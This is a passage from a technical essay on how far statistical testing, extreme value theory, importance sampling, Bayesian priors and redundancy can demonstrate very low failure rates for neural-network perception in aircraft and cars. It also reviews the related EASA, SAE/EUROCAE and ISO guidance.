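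Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting a second year. To put the probability of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, the observer must already have seen about a billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini found that good engineering practice and models of the system's structure add some confidence, but not enough to support a failure probability that low without such a long record.

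Neither paper concerns neural networks, but the calculations in both use only a system's failure times, so they apply unchanged to a perception component.

For cars, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If fatal crashes do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

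A large fleet in ordinary use gathers hours much faster. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach 3 billion hours in about eight years. But passengers would already have taken the risk that the test was meant to rule out, and the count would have to restart with each new version of the network.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The zero-failure rule treats a run with an error of 0.59 m as no different from a run with an error of 0.01 m. Extreme value theory uses the sizes of the largest errors to estimate how often even larger ones occur. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which errors exceed a high threshold r approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

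P(R > r + y) ≈ p · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here R is the largest error in a run, p is the share of runs in which R exceeds r, σ is the typical size of the excess, and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins. If ξ is 0, the tail falls as exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, errors have a maximum size. If ξ is positive, very large errors remain fairly likely.

Suppose the lane-keeping team records 10,000 runs. The largest error exceeds 0.2 m in 100 of them and exceeds the tolerance of 0.6 m in none. The zero-failure rule bounds the failure probability at 300 in a million. With σ = 0.05 m and ξ = 0, the Pareto formula gives about 3 in a million, which looks like a hundredfold gain.

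With only 100 large errors, though, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1. If ξ is 0.2 and σ is unchanged, the failure probability is 84 in a million. If ξ is −0.2, no error can exceed 0.45 m and the probability is zero. Most of the apparent gain therefore depends on the value of ξ, which can't be estimated precisely from so few errors, and this dependence grows further out in the tail.

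The formula also assumes a regular tail, in which the causes of moderate errors also produce the extreme ones. Blur and sensor noise may behave this way, but a network that locks on to the next lane's marking jumps to an error of a whole lane width without producing intermediate errors. If this happens in one run in 20,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 10,000 runs contains it. In that case, the formula would fit the observed errors well, but the estimate of 3 in a million would be at least 17 times too low.

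### Simulating the rare cases

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Each simulated run has a weight equal to its probability in normal driving divided by its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose that one simulated drive in 100,000 combines low sun with a wet road, and that the network fails on 1% of those drives and never fails otherwise. The true failure probability is one in 10 million, so ordinary simulation would need 10 million drives to produce one failure on average. The team instead simulates 20,000 drives and gives half of them low sun and a wet road. It sees about 100 failures, weights each by 1/50,000, and recovers the true failure probability with a standard error of about 10%.

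But this estimate is low only because the other 10,000 drives contained no failures. On their own, those drives show only that failures in other conditions occur on at most 0.03% of drives, which is 3,000 times larger than the estimate. If the network also fails under a rare kind of street lamp that the simulation hardly ever draws, the estimate will be too low, and its small standard error will not reflect the missed failures. The team has to know in advance where the failures are, or search for them and assume that the search found them all.

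The method also needs a simulator that reproduces how often each condition occurs and the errors the network makes under it. Claiming a failure probability of one in 10 million would require the distance τ between simulated and real runs to be less than one in 10 million, which no sample can certify.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was. Butler and Finelli saw little hope in testing faster than real time, because a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and each one takes time to process and check. Today, 100,000 simulators running at ten times real time could simulate 3 billion hours in 125 days.

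### Starting from a partial prior

Bayesian inference can use knowledge from outside the test, such as the record of earlier products. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates, and engineers can rarely justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior and completes it in the way that gives the most pessimistic result.

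Suppose that before testing, the team is confident with probability θ that its system fails in at most a fraction ε₀ of cases. It wants to claim the weaker limit ε. After N independent cases without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε₀)ᴺ / [θ(1 − ε₀)ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ᴺ].

This comes from the least favourable prior consistent with the team's statement. That prior places probability θ exactly at ε₀, where a good system is most likely to fail the test, and the remaining 1 − θ just above ε, where a bad system is most likely to pass.

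A team that is 90% confident before testing that a system fails in at most one in 100,000 cases needs about 8,300 failure-free cases to become 95% confident that it fails in at most one in 10,000. The zero-failure rule requires about 30,000. However, the team's 95% is a degree of belief about this system, not the confidence 1 − δ.

The saving disappears at the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. A team that is already 90% confident of one failure in 10 billion hours still needs 830 million failure-free hours to claim the target with 95% confidence. A million-hour test would raise its confidence only from 90% to 90.01%, so almost all of the final confidence would come from the team's initial belief.

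For conventional software, a proof that the code meets its specification can support such a belief. A perception component has no complete specification to prove it against, and similar networks can fail in different ways, so the 90% would have to come largely from expert judgement.

### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy can replace one impractically large test with several smaller ones. Suppose an aircraft has two perception channels, each of which fails in one case in 10,000, and is in danger only if both fail at once. If the failures are independent, the probability of a double failure is 1/10,000 squared, or one in 100 million. Supporting the individual rates at 95% confidence would require about 30,000 failure-free cases per channel, while testing the pair directly would require about 300 million.

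Now suppose that both channels fail only in fog, that 1% of cases are foggy, and that each channel fails in 1% of the foggy cases. Each still fails once in 10,000 cases overall. Even if the two fail independently within the fog, the probability of a double failure is 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, which is 100 times the probability if they failed independently across all cases. If both fail in the same foggy cases, the pair fails once in 10,000 cases, so the second channel adds no protection.

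The team could try to measure how often the two channels fail together. For the pair to reach a failure rate of one in 100 million, the second channel must fail in at most one in 10,000 of the cases where the first fails. To show this, the team needs about 30,000 cases where the first channel fails and the second works. The first channel fails only once in 10,000 cases, so collecting that many failures again takes about 300 million cases.

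Butler and Finelli make the same point about three versions of a program that vote on each output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million and the system processes one input a second. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour. They also describe a system whose versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test it for 100 years, most likely see no coincident failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

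In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The average failure rate was 0.07%, and versions failed together so much more often than they would have if their failures were independent that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli note that such an experiment can disprove independence for unreliable programs but can never establish it for very reliable ones.

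Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review the evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* and conclude that separately developed versions can be expected to improve reliability, but that there is no agreement on how much. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others for every version, as fog is for both channels in the example. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to share more weaknesses than two trained on different ones. A camera and a radar fail for more varied physical reasons, but a team still has to argue that heavy rain, a wrong map or a fault in a shared power supply will rarely make both fail.

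When two channels disagree, it is also unclear which one to trust. An aircraft on approach can respond to a disagreement by climbing away and trying again, but a car in fast traffic may not have an equally safe response.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities rely on assurance levels for software and have not asked developers to test it for 3 billion hours. The levels run from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more reviews, tests and independent checking. The target of one in a billion applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, and engineers calculate the probability of those failures mainly from the failure rates of hardware.

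DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data such as the rate at which testers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that such methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". By contrast, IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, although it acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

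A neural network does not fit the usual process, which requires engineers to be able to trace the code back to the requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains the gap. Training produces the network's detailed design, and nobody can trace the weights directly to the functions that the aircraft needs. The 2025 document is a set of slides for an American regulator's meeting, by a joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE.

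#### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its process for certifying machine learning "learning assurance". Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them under human oversight. Applicants must define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and give quantifiable guarantees about performance on new data. A distribution-free bound can contribute to those guarantees but does not replace the rest of the process. EASA sets no single sample size or failure rate that would be enough for approval.

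*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives. Applicants therefore have to justify their statistical method as well as its result.

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by the agency and a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network is transferred to the operational hardware. Engineers often round a network's weights so that it runs faster on a small processor. The rounded network can make different errors, so a bound computed for the original does not automatically apply to it. The simplest solution is to run the calibration data through the version that will fly.

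The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules have yet to come. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not published its responses as of September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

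In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. A perception component that lands an aircraft without a pilot's supervision would count as advanced automation.

#### The joint standard and its ceiling

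The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that authorities could accept as a way to comply with their rules. The draft first issue covers only supervised learning with networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for airborne software above assurance level C, a limit the committee presents as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still describes the document as a draft and gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target for publication.

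In a large passenger aircraft, a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A, which the draft does not cover. This excludes any network that could cause a crash on its own. The limit is less restrictive for small aircraft. EUROCAE notes that in many light aeroplanes, a function whose failure would be catastrophic may need only level C.

For large aircraft, level C usually corresponds to failures that the rules allow about once in 100,000 hours. The first row of the table above covers that rate, and 1,000 aircraft could collect the failure-free hours in 12 days of continuous flight. The ceiling therefore falls roughly where direct statistical testing becomes practical. Level C still prescribes development work instead of test hours, so it is not a statistical requirement.

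The committee's slides contain two views of what such a test would mean. In the first, a deployed network is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. In the second, safety in machine learning means meeting set performance thresholds, with some errors accepted. A failure probability has a role only in the second view, which also requires an argument that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate the accepted errors. The joining theorem provides that argument.

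#### Operating conditions and the landing problem

Any accepted error rate applies to a stated range of operating conditions, called the operational design domain. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) propose defining this domain through explicit parameters and classifying the data a network may receive by how they relate to the parameters' limits. But listing parameters does not ensure that a sample is representative. For example, the limits may include an approach at dusk in rain, yet the calibration data will contain no examples of one if the team recorded dusk approaches and rainy approaches only separately.

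European rules for automatic landing accept statistical evidence, but they limit failures under adverse conditions as well as on average. Under the certification specifications for all-weather operations, CS-AWO, an aircraft may touch down too short of the normal landing area, or too far to one side, at most about once in a million landings on average. With one condition, such as the wind, held at its worst permitted value, the limit is about one in 100,000. This second limit rules out a system that performs well overall but badly in a crosswind. Applicants normally show that they meet both limits by simulating a large number of landings and checking the simulator against flight tests.

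Those simulations rely on radio guidance, whose errors have standard limits and well-understood models. Camera-based guidance has neither, so a team would need to show that its simulated runway images lead the network to make realistic errors. Without a simulator validated in this way, the zero-failure rule requires 3 million independent landings without a failure to bound the failure probability at one in a million.

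*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to two networks that draw a box around the runway. The calibrated boxes contain the runway at a rate the user chooses. At a miss rate of one in a million, a finite conformal bound would need at least 999,999 exchangeable samples, and in practice each approach supplies only one. Conformal prediction can therefore support a runway detector within a system, where other instruments catch its misses, long before it can support the detector alone.

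### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Two international documents cover learned perception in cars. ISO 21448 (2022) concerns accidents in which nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI.

ISO 21448 accepts statistical evidence more directly than the aviation documents do. Developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, derive a validation target from it, and test until they meet the target. The standard does not fix one failure rate for every function. Developers must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, because testing known scenarios cannot show how often an unknown one will occur.

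An informative part of the standard expresses the acceptable rate of harm as the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by three conditional probabilities: that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it could cause harm, that the people involved fail to prevent an accident, and that the accident is severe enough.

Suppose a car's developers accept severe harm from sudden, needless braking once in 100 million hours. Another car follows closely 5% of the time, its driver fails to react in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the resulting collisions cause severe harm. The car can then brake needlessly once in 5,000 hours and still meet the target, and 15,000 hours without such an event are enough to show this with 95% confidence. Testing the rate of severe harm directly would take 300 million hours.

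This saving is the counterpart of the lane-keeping car's harmless errors. It depends entirely on the three probabilities, which must describe the moments when the network fails. If shadows under bridges trigger the braking and traffic bunches up there, 5% is too low. If drivers fail to react in every case instead of one in ten, the test has to be ten times as long.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with how developers set safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data and build a documented argument that it is safe. Measured error rates can serve as evidence in that argument, but the document sets no general failure rate that a network must meet. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), an information report with no mandatory requirements, describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering safety throughout development and deployment. Developers can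 therefore keep adding evidence after the car goes on sale, when the fleet can accumulate more driving hours than any test programme could.
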